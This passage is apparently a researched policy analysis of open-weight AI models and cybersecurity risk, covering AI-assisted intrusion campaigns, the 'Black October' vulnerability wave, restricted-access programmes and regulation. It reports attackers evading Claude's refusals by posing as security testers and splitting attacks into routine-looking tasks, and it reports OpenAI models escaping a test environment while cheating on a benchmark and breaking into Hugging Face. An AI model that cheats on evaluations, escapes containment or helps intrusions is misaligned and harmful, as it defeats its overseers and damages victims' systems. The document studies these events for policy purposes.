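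The human operators chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to start an attack and which stolen data to keep. Copies of Claude scanned the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. They mostly used standard open-source security tools. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People still made the key decisions, so the campaign is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' later statement that no known attack had been carried out by AI alone.

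In one example from Anthropic's account, Claude spent one to four hours finding a way in and using it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. At that rate, 30 targets would take Claude 30 to 120 hours and the operators at most five. The main gain was probably that the group could run far more intrusions with the same staff.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its claims.

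Anthropic could read the requests, and at peak times Claude received several per second, far more than people could have typed. This is strong evidence that Claude did much of the work. Outsiders can't check the records, though, and Anthropic names no victims and doesn't explain exactly how it calculated the 80 to 90 percent. It also has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is capable and that its monitoring works. The campaign had no comparison group either, and a well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations more slowly without Claude.

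In this case, a high refusal rate would have been misleading. Anthropic trains Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, but the operators posed as security testers and divided the attack into tasks that looked routine. Che and colleagues later found the same weakness when they broke attacks into harmless-looking steps. A test in which agents attack a simulated network would have given a better warning, because it measures whether a model can link such steps.

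Anthropic's monitoring ended the group's use of the accounts it found, but only after the first intrusions. Over ten days, the company banned these accounts, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its systems for detecting similar attacks.

### GLM, Kimi and the problem of attribution

There is no similarly well-documented attack for a GLM or Kimi model. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, published soon after GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security described posts on Russian-language hacking forums about how easily users could get past the model's refusals. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, said criminals could now build their own versions of the malicious chatbots they had been buying from one another. These reports show that criminals were interested in the model,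 but not that any had used it in an attack. Baker also said that much of the AI-made malware seen so far wasn't very good.

Such an attack would be hard to recognise. Anthropic identified GTG-1002's use of Claude from its own records, and CERT-UA identified LameHug's use of Qwen because the malware's calls to the model had to include its name. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no records with a provider, and the finished exploit may contain no sign of which model wrote it. Police sometimes find an attacker's computers, but most victims see only the results of the attack.

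A simple calculation shows how little the lack of confirmed cases proves. If investigators have a probability d of tracing any one attack to the model behind it, and they trace each attack independently, then:

probability that they trace none of n attacks = (1 − d)^n

Suppose attackers have used an open-weight model in 20 attacks. If investigators can trace only 5 percent of attacks run on private copies, they have a 36 percent chance of tracing none of the 20. If the attackers had instead used a monitored closed model, and investigators could trace half of such attacks, the chance of tracing none would be about one in a million. These rates are invented, but the real ones probably differ in the same direction. If so, closed models will appear in the public record more often than their share of attacks warrants.

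### "Black October": disclosures, attempts and break-ins

In October 2026, several serious security problems became public within days of one another, and people in the industry began to call the month "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70 percent of websites. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that the security companies Calif and Wiz had found the flaws with AI, Calif using OpenAI's models and Wiz using its own. Both reported them to the PHP Foundation so it could prepare a fix. Researchers had known about some of the underlying problems but thought them too complex to exploit.

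These were discoveries by defenders, and the AI tools known to have played a part weren't downloadable GLM or Kimi models. Attacks followed, but less often than the alarm suggested. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reviews what happened to each problem:

| Problem | Fixed or blocked | Known attacks about two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PHP2Shell | October 21 | Widespread attempts; attackers took over 24 firewalls |
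| Brotli, a compression tool | October 21 | US government lists it as exploited; few public details |
| Plex, home media software | Early August | Confirmed break-ins that installed hidden cryptocurrency miners |
| GitLab, newer flaw | October 21 | None reported |
| GitLab, earlier flaw | October 12 | Attempts, including one against the Alpine Linux project |
| eMudhra website certificates | October 17 | None confirmed |

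Counts of attempts are particularly easy to misread. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to use the PHP flaws in the first 45 minutes, and later millions. As of October 24, the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack. Two days later, the security company Dream Research reported the firewall break-ins in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Most attempts fail because attackers usually have to adjust a PHP2Shell exploit to each target. When another company replayed a recorded Brotli attack in its lab, the last stage failed in all 50 attempts.

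Flaws can also disrupt services before anyone exploits them. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution while it installed updates. According to Wiz, nearly half of the affected organisations still had vulnerable machines a week after the PHP fix.

The firewall attack is the clearest of the possible links between October's disclosures and AI-assisted crime. Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. In Hacktron's tests, leading models adapted the PHP exploit to a new target within hours, but the open models it tried never did. This makes an open-weight model a less likely source of the exploit but doesn't rule one out, because the attackers may have had better supporting software or more patience. Hacktron sells security services, so its comparison would benefit from independent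 confirmation.

More flaws became public after the main wave. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes one in Linux that lets an attacker take over certain servers remotely. An Anthropic researcher reported it, and Claude wrote a working demonstration. About 2.1 million servers had the relevant network feature enabled, and a security researcher saw signs that someone was searching for them. As of early November, Hackaday knew of no mass attacks.

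A rising count of vulnerabilities therefore reflects how many people are looking for them more than how many are breaking in, as The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* also points out. Mowshowitz, in *AI #192*, thought that security testers and other well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important break-ins so far. He expected that to change eventually, and called the current period borrowed time.

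### Lambert's claim and his revision

Shortly before this wave, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He thought GLM-5.3 was just as capable, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after its release. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new kind of danger. He wrote that predictions of severe harm from open weights were falsifiable and likely to be wrong.

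Lambert was right to ask for predictions that could be proved wrong, but GLM-5.3's first month was a weak test of them. Attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and private use of downloaded weights would rarely become publicly known. GLM-5.3 also wasn't clearly equal to Anthropic's best models. It nearly matched Mythos Preview on one exploit benchmark but trailed Mythos 5 on others.

Defenders also had several extra months. Fasano and colleagues write that trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Some of those flaws would still have been unpatched if anyone could have downloaded the model in April. The head start may partly explain why September was calm with GLM-5.3, so we can't conclude that an April leak of Mythos would have been equally calm.

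After the October disclosures, Lambert asked in his podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) whether he had been wrong. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He expects a costly period in which the software industry is forced to change how it works, and he now doubts that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gives more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting disaster.

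Lambert still thinks that some of the warnings in April were exaggerated. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, for example, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert disagrees, citing Epoch AI's Firefox result, because an attacker who has the exploit must still set up a website and get people to visit it. That is true of the experiment, but it is a modest obstacle for criminals who already do this.

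October's events are poor evidence for or against Lambert's claim, because the flaws came to light largely through defenders' use of strong closed models, and the confirmed break-ins haven't been linked to open weights. Conditions were also about to change, because Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4. Ament and colleagues thought, based on early benchmark results, that this model might be better than GLM-5.3 at turning fixes into attacks.

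## Arguments for release, delay and restricted access

People in the debate over open weights disagree mainly about whether a very capable model helps attackers or defenders more once anyone can download it, and whether defenders should have it first. Few of them want to ban open weights outright or to publish every model.

### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, while US officials were debating how to respond to the popularity of Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which it signed along with Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies. CBS News reported more than 70 signatories, and by August 3 there were more than 270. They included Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed models.

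Much of the letter is about economics. The companies expect open weights to lower prices, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. On security, they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use to detect and simulate attacks. They also argue that more people can find a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards when the weights are public. They admit that a developer can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

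The companies compare open weights to open-source software, which outsiders can inspect and improve, but the comparison holds only partly. Maintainers can correct a flaw in open-source software, and most users will eventually install the correction. Researchers can also find a weakness in an open model's safeguards, but an attacker has no reason to switch to a safer version. Scrutiny therefore improves later models more than the one already released. Kapoor and colleagues add that some research, such as tracing a model's biases to their origin, also requires the training data, which developers usually keep private.

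The letter also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That could work for a closed model, whose developer can tighten the safeguards after an incident. With open weights, the developer can't undo the release after the first demonstrated harm.

### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face is the best example of a defender who needed an open model. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spent a weekend moving between internal clusters of machines. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and did in hours what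 would usually take days. This also let it analyse the records without sending the stolen credentials in them outside the company.

A provider could have solved part of this problem by approving Hugging Face as a defender in advance. But approval helps little if a company applies during a break-in, and even with approval, Hugging Face would have had to send the credentials to an outside service. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

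The example is also weaker support for publishing the most dangerous models. GLM-5.2 could analyse the attack even though it hadn't built a complete exploit in government tests, so a defender who uses a model to read logs may not need one that can break into a browser.

OpenAI found that its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had carried out the break-in while running with reduced refusals. The models had escaped from a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). This supports the letter's point that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe. But OpenAI could trace the attack to its own models, which a developer usually can't do when someone runs a private copy of open weights.

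### Saxe's argument about adoption

Defenders benefit from wide access only if they make good use of it before attackers do. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects that they will, because defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing hardware, and can check their software before releasing it. They also have a stronger reason to adopt AI, because they are already losing, whereas a skilled team of attackers can get into almost any organisation with existing methods. Saxe points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming how attackers work.

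Defenders' advantage in numbers is smaller than it looks, because each has to protect its own systems and an attacker needs only one that is out of date. More hardware helps a company find flaws in its software but doesn't make its customers install the fixes. A week after October's PHP fix, nearly half of the affected organisations still had vulnerable machines.

Saxe's case for wide access is strongest for closed models. He wants their developers to offer cyber capabilities widely and watch for abuse, because attackers are unlikely to rely on a service that monitors and blocks them. He accepts that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers more capability, and that no one could monitor how they used it. He would publish them anyway, because he fears that companies in democracies will otherwise run Chinese models that can execute commands on their servers. He considers this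 a much greater risk than use by attackers, and he doubts that the United States and China could agree to stop the spread of such models.

That is a reason for an American company to publish a model that can compete with Chinese ones, but not for Z.ai to publish GLM-5.3. The American model also wouldn't need to be exceptional at building exploits to compete, since most customers want it for ordinary work. The calm Saxe described on July 1 came before anyone could download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

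The argument that rivals will publish anyway depends on how good their models already are. In July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that restricting the leading models did nothing about the ones people had already downloaded. Semgrep had tested GLM-5.2 on a common flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a record. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent and the best Claude model scored 37 percent on a measure that combines how many flaws a model finds with how often its reports are right. Semgrep ran this test only once, on one kind of flaw.

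But Dennison also said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits. Publishing the weights of a model that was close would have given attackers a new capability that month, as the release of GLM-5.3 did in August.

### Objections to permanent release

Days after the letter appeared, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He objects to powerful open models because developers can hardly monitor them and can't withdraw them.

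Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In his example from biology, a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years. The example doesn't apply directly to software, which developers can often fix in days. The more relevant comparison is between how long it takes to build an exploit and how long users take to install an update. GLM-5.3 took at most 48 hours to turn a published Firefox fix into an attack, and many people take longer than that to update.

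He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that judgments of a release's risk are based on evidence. The tests would still need a standard for open weights, because a closed model might pass only with filters that its developer runs.

AISI, which has no model to sell, also describes the risk from highly capable open models as persistent and irreversible. It doesn't oppose open weights in general, and some of its own safety research requires them. It treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, since defenders can use the leading closed models before attackers get similar ability without the safeguards.

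OpenAI's position is between the two camps. It signed the letter, but its cybersecurity action plan rejects both unrestricted release and what OpenAI describes as a system in which only a few organisations have the best cyber models. A company can oppose a ban on open weights and keep its own most dangerous model closed without contradicting itself.

Each side also has a financial interest. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from models that only they can supply. Axios notes that cheap open models could reduce those two companies' profit margins as they prepare to go public. These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims, especially about which side adopts AI faster. The interests matter less where a company concedes a point that hurts its own case, as the signatories did about losing control of weights and Amodei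 did about the value of most open models.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Whether a particular release adds much risk is partly a question of fact. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed studies of seven kinds of misuse in 2024 and found that most hadn't clearly measured what open models added. They proposed a framework of six steps for doing so. The table applies it to GLM-5.3 on the day Z.ai published the weights, for one possible attack:

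| Step | What the assessor works out | GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, and how | A criminal gang turns a published fix into a web page that steals visitors' files |
| Existing risk | How likely the attack is without the open model | Experts and restricted closed models can already build such exploits |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Weekly updates, and security companies that look for malicious pages |
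| Evidence of marginal risk | What the open model adds | Later tests: attacks on six out of six versions, for about $1,000 each in computing |
| Ease of defending | Whether defenders can adapt to the added risk | Mozilla can deliver fixes sooner after making them public |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer | Nobody has measured how the gang would do without the model |

The first step narrows the assessment to a specific kind of cyberattack, because a model that is useless for writing better phishing emails may still be very good at building exploits.

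How much risk the release added depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency with its own exploit developers would gain little from GLM-5.3 except speed. A gang that can't hire such people had poor alternatives in August, because no earlier open-weight model was known to be as good at building exploits and the best closed models were filtered or restricted. It is therefore hard to argue that the release added little risk from such gangs, although nobody knows how many victims would result.

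Kapoor and colleagues used automated searches for vulnerabilities as an example of low marginal risk, because there was already evidence about such searches from earlier technology. That was reasonable in 2024, when models were much worse at exploiting the vulnerabilities they found.

The strongest argument for release is that software can be easy to defend, but this depends on how quickly its maker can deliver fixes. Mozilla controls how quickly Firefox updates reach users, so it can respond if attackers become faster. The maker of a cheap router may take months to deliver a fix, if it delivers one at all. The same model could therefore add much more risk for the router's owner than for a Firefox user.

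The six steps include no limit on acceptable added risk and no method for weighing that risk against the benefits. They also don't address the rising-baseline objection when a developer applies them to one release at a time.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose restricted access for Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, it announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave the model to selected defenders so that they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

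By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but extra effort is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

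Fixing flaws in other people's software went much more slowly. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview estimated that 6,202 of its findings were high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as that serious, or 62.4 percent. If the rest were similar:

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870 serious vulnerabilities

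By May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they had no time to write more fixes. These figures were early, since developers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before a researcher publishes it.

The later figures were still low. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public records when the project was nearly five months old. The counts in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* appear to cover the open-source scans, not the partners' own code:

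| | Findings | Share of all findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All findings | 26,153 | 100% |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 10.5% |
| Reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed | 2,096 | 8.0% |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 | 0.9% |
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |

Anthropic's dashboard listed more fixes, 421. Even if all of those were for serious flaws, fixing 3,870 at that pace would take almost four years. The pace should rise as more reports reach maintainers, but people still have to check each one. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3 percent, so some of the backlog is less urgent than it appears.

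The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted the results from the start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project a great publicity move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust its figures without the details. Anthropic withheld the details because they would help attackers before users had the fixes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #2*, had already proposed a fair test of whether Mythos was better, in which doubters would try to find new flaws of similar severity with other models, at a similar speed and cost.

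### OpenAI's programme and the people left out

*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a similar programme that OpenAI began two months before Glasswing. It aimed to reach many more people than Glasswing. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, and its models refuse fewer requests from those who pass. A smaller group gets models trained specifically for security work.

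These checks make a large difference to what a customer can do. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the models on requests for work such as combining exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only vetted professionals can use, completed 95 percent of the requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5 percent. An honest defender who hasn't passed the checks therefore gets almost no help with this work from GPT-5.6.

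OpenAI has also worked on fixes. Its code-scanning service had covered more than 30,000 codebases by June, according to *Daybreak* (2026). Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the software had classified about 500,000 more as fixed. These totals aren't comparable with Garrity's, because many customers were repairing their own code and not all the findings were serious. For open-source projects, OpenAI paid security researchers to check each report and prepare a fix before the report reached the maintainers. This approach deals more directly with the shortage of people that slowed Anthropic's reports, and a first five-day effort added dozens of fixes to several projects.

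Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted Mythos Preview. Security companies without access risk falling behind competitors that have it, and the two developers can sell to selected customers a product they consider too dangerous for everyone else. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project had added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, which means the project had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

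Restricting access can also exclude people who need privacy. OpenAI warns that it may limit access to its permissive models for customers who don't let it keep records of their requests, and a hospital or government agency may insist that it keep none.

Anthropic later let more defenders benefit from Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. From August, large customers could have the model scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers can't ask it to build an exploit, which should reduce misuse. But a suggested fix also reveals where the flaw is, so Anthropic still has to make sure that customers scan only their own code. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals. *Claude Mythos 5.2* is still available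 only to vetted organisations.

### What the head start was worth

Partners had access to Mythos Preview for about 20 weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that nearly matched it at building exploits on one benchmark. In June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came out less than three months after that prediction.

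A head start protects users from a particular flaw only if they have installed the fix before attackers get a similar model. So defenders benefit from the flaws they find during only part of the period:

useful search time = head start − time from finding a flaw to installing its fix

Suppose a company takes two weeks to write a fix and its users take six weeks to install it. With a head start of 20 weeks, the company can search for flaws for 12 weeks and have every fix installed in time. If each finding first waits ten weeks for someone to check it, users will have fixes in time only for flaws found in the first two weeks. Z.ai's 11-day delay would give this company no useful search time.

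The waiting times are invented, but they show why the same head start helped some defenders more than others. Mozilla can fix its own browser and send the update to users automatically. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have hundreds of unread reports, and a factory may not update its machines for a year.

Published fixes can make people who are slow to install them less safe, as the Firefox experiment showed. Project Glasswing led to many more fixes than usual, and attackers with an open model can now use those fixes against anyone who hasn't updated.

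Restricting access to Mythos gave defenders several months to fix thousands of serious flaws. It would have helped more if, before the scans began, Anthropic had arranged for enough people to check and fix the open-source findings. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. That month, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that open models had made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. This was premature, because no open model could then build exploits comparable to Mythos's.

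### What a developer of open weights can still do

Vetted access depends on keeping the weights private, but the developer of an open model can still add safeguards before release. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares the main ones. A developer can publish a filter along with the model, though an attacker will leave it out. It can also train the model to resist harmful changes, but people can undo the effects of current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

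AISI considers filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the two most important measures. In research by AISI, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective as defences added later at resisting harmful further training, and it didn't significantly reduce the model's general performance.

Filtering training data is probably much harder to use against hacking than against biological weapons. A developer can remove papers on making viruses more dangerous and still have a good general assistant, since few users need that knowledge. But writing exploits takes the same knowledge as writing other software. To find a flaw, a model has to understand how a program uses memory, what an input will do and why the code fails, and a good programming assistant needs the same understanding. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber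 capabilities to its general skill at coding and reasoning, and removing hacking manuals from the training data wouldn't remove that skill.

An attacker could also restore a model's missing hacking knowledge more easily than missing knowledge of dangerous biology. A computer can check in seconds whether an exploit works, so the model can practise thousands of times and learn from the results. Checking an answer about biology may require laboratory experiments.

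In security, even successful filtering would hurt defenders, who want open models that can recognise an attack and test whether a flaw is real. If a developer had removed enough knowledge to make the model useless to an intruder, Hugging Face might not have been able to use it either. Amodei mentions another possibility, research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training. If developers could confine exploit skills to one part of a model, they could leave that part out of the published weights, but they would still have to show that attackers couldn't easily train the skills back in.

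The other measure that AISI ranks highest is an audit with full access to the weights, which lets outside testers alter the model as an attacker would. OpenAI's own researchers altered gpt-oss in this way.

A developer can respond to a bad result by releasing the model in stages. It can offer the model through its own service first, give vetted defenders fuller access, and publish the weights only after those defenders have had time to fix the flaws they find. If fixes take eight weeks to reach users, the delay must last at least that long to protect anyone, and a useful delay would be several months. Most customers could use the service in the meantime, though people who need a private copy would have to wait. The developer would also risk losing its lead to a rival that published first, which may be why Z.ai waited only 11 days.

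## Rules on releasing open-weight models

A developer that delays a release on its own may lose its lead to a rival, but a law could make all developers wait. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights. China requires some developers to register first and has proposed licences and bans.

### The European Union

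The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 53 exempts open models from some paperwork, mainly technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add other models. Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find.

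Training compute is a poor guide to hacking skill. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million processor-hours. If each processor did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a plausible rate for the hardware, the total was:

2,100,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^24

That is less than a third of the EU's threshold, so the Act would probably not have required any of the cyber tests OpenAI ran. GLM-5.3 also became much better at building exploits through post-training alone.

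The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) covers hacking, which Article 55 doesn't mention. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories with systemic-risk models must always assess "cyber offence", which covers help with large, sophisticated attacks, including finding vulnerabilities, generating exploits and making attacks easier for beginners.

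The code mainly requires tests of capability. Testers must draw out as much capability as realistic attackers could, which can include training the model further and giving it better tools, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. An uplift trial would be useful evidence, but the code doesn't require one. Safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them, and the developer must account for how it will release the model. A refusal rate measured on the unaltered model is therefore weak evidence if the weights will be public.

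Signatories set their own limits on acceptable risk and promise not to release a model that exceeds them. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the weights have already been published, such an order would apply only to the developer's own copy.

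### American federal policy

No federal law requires developers to test models for cyber misuse before releasing them. NTIA's 2024 report advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish them.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order asking leading developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests. Agencies get up to 30 days with a model before its release, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. Agencies could therefore test an open-weight model while its developer can still withhold its weights.

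The United States uses export law to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, but that law does not cover published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not apply to published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

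### The June 2026 restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The US government has used a licence requirement to restrict access to closed models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, while Mythos 5, the version without its cybersecurity safeguards, remained available only to selected users. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model.

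Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The letter didn't order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after the first letter, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision followed a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.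 DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

The June letter cut off access almost immediately, including for defenders, but its legal basis was less secure. For years, Commerce had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

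The same letter would have had little effect if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9. People downloaded GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times in its first eight days, or roughly 12,000 times a day. At that rate, people would have downloaded Fable 5 about 35,000 times before the letter arrived.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, while Anthropic's models were offline. *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026) treats the release as evidence that restricting American models no longer slows attackers, because GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. But the independent test it cites, Semgrep's, covered only one kind of flaw, and GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. So in June, restricting Mythos 5 still kept a scarce ability from attackers. That became much harder to argue after Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August.

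### Bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want the government to have clearer power to block models. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senate negotiators worked on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies, according to a September report (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

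By December there were three main proposals, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

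For open weights, the timing of these powers matters more than their strength. A regulator with the power to shut a model down could use it at any time on a model that runs on a company's servers, but it would be too late once the weights were published. Of these powers, only approval before release would reliably work for both kinds of model. It would also require the regulator to make the difficult decision of how much hacking skill is too much, which developers themselves haven't settled.

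Other lawmakers want more American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote their use and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Promoting American open models is compatible with restricting releases if the government blocks only a few exceptionally capable models.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. It covers open weights because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and report serious incidents. The law doesn't prescribe a cyber test or a passing score, and it doesn't let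 the state block a release.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An operation like GTG-1002, in which people approved the main decisions, might not qualify, however much work the model did. A criminal gang's use of a model to write exploits for ordinary theft would not qualify either.

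New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could notice that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but an annual audit may come months after the company releases the weights.

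Congress could still override such laws. A House draft from June would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. In exchange, large developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months to check that they followed their safety plans, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

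### China

China has regulated public AI services since 2023. According to China Policy, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion. These rules cover services, so publishing weights alone doesn't trigger them.

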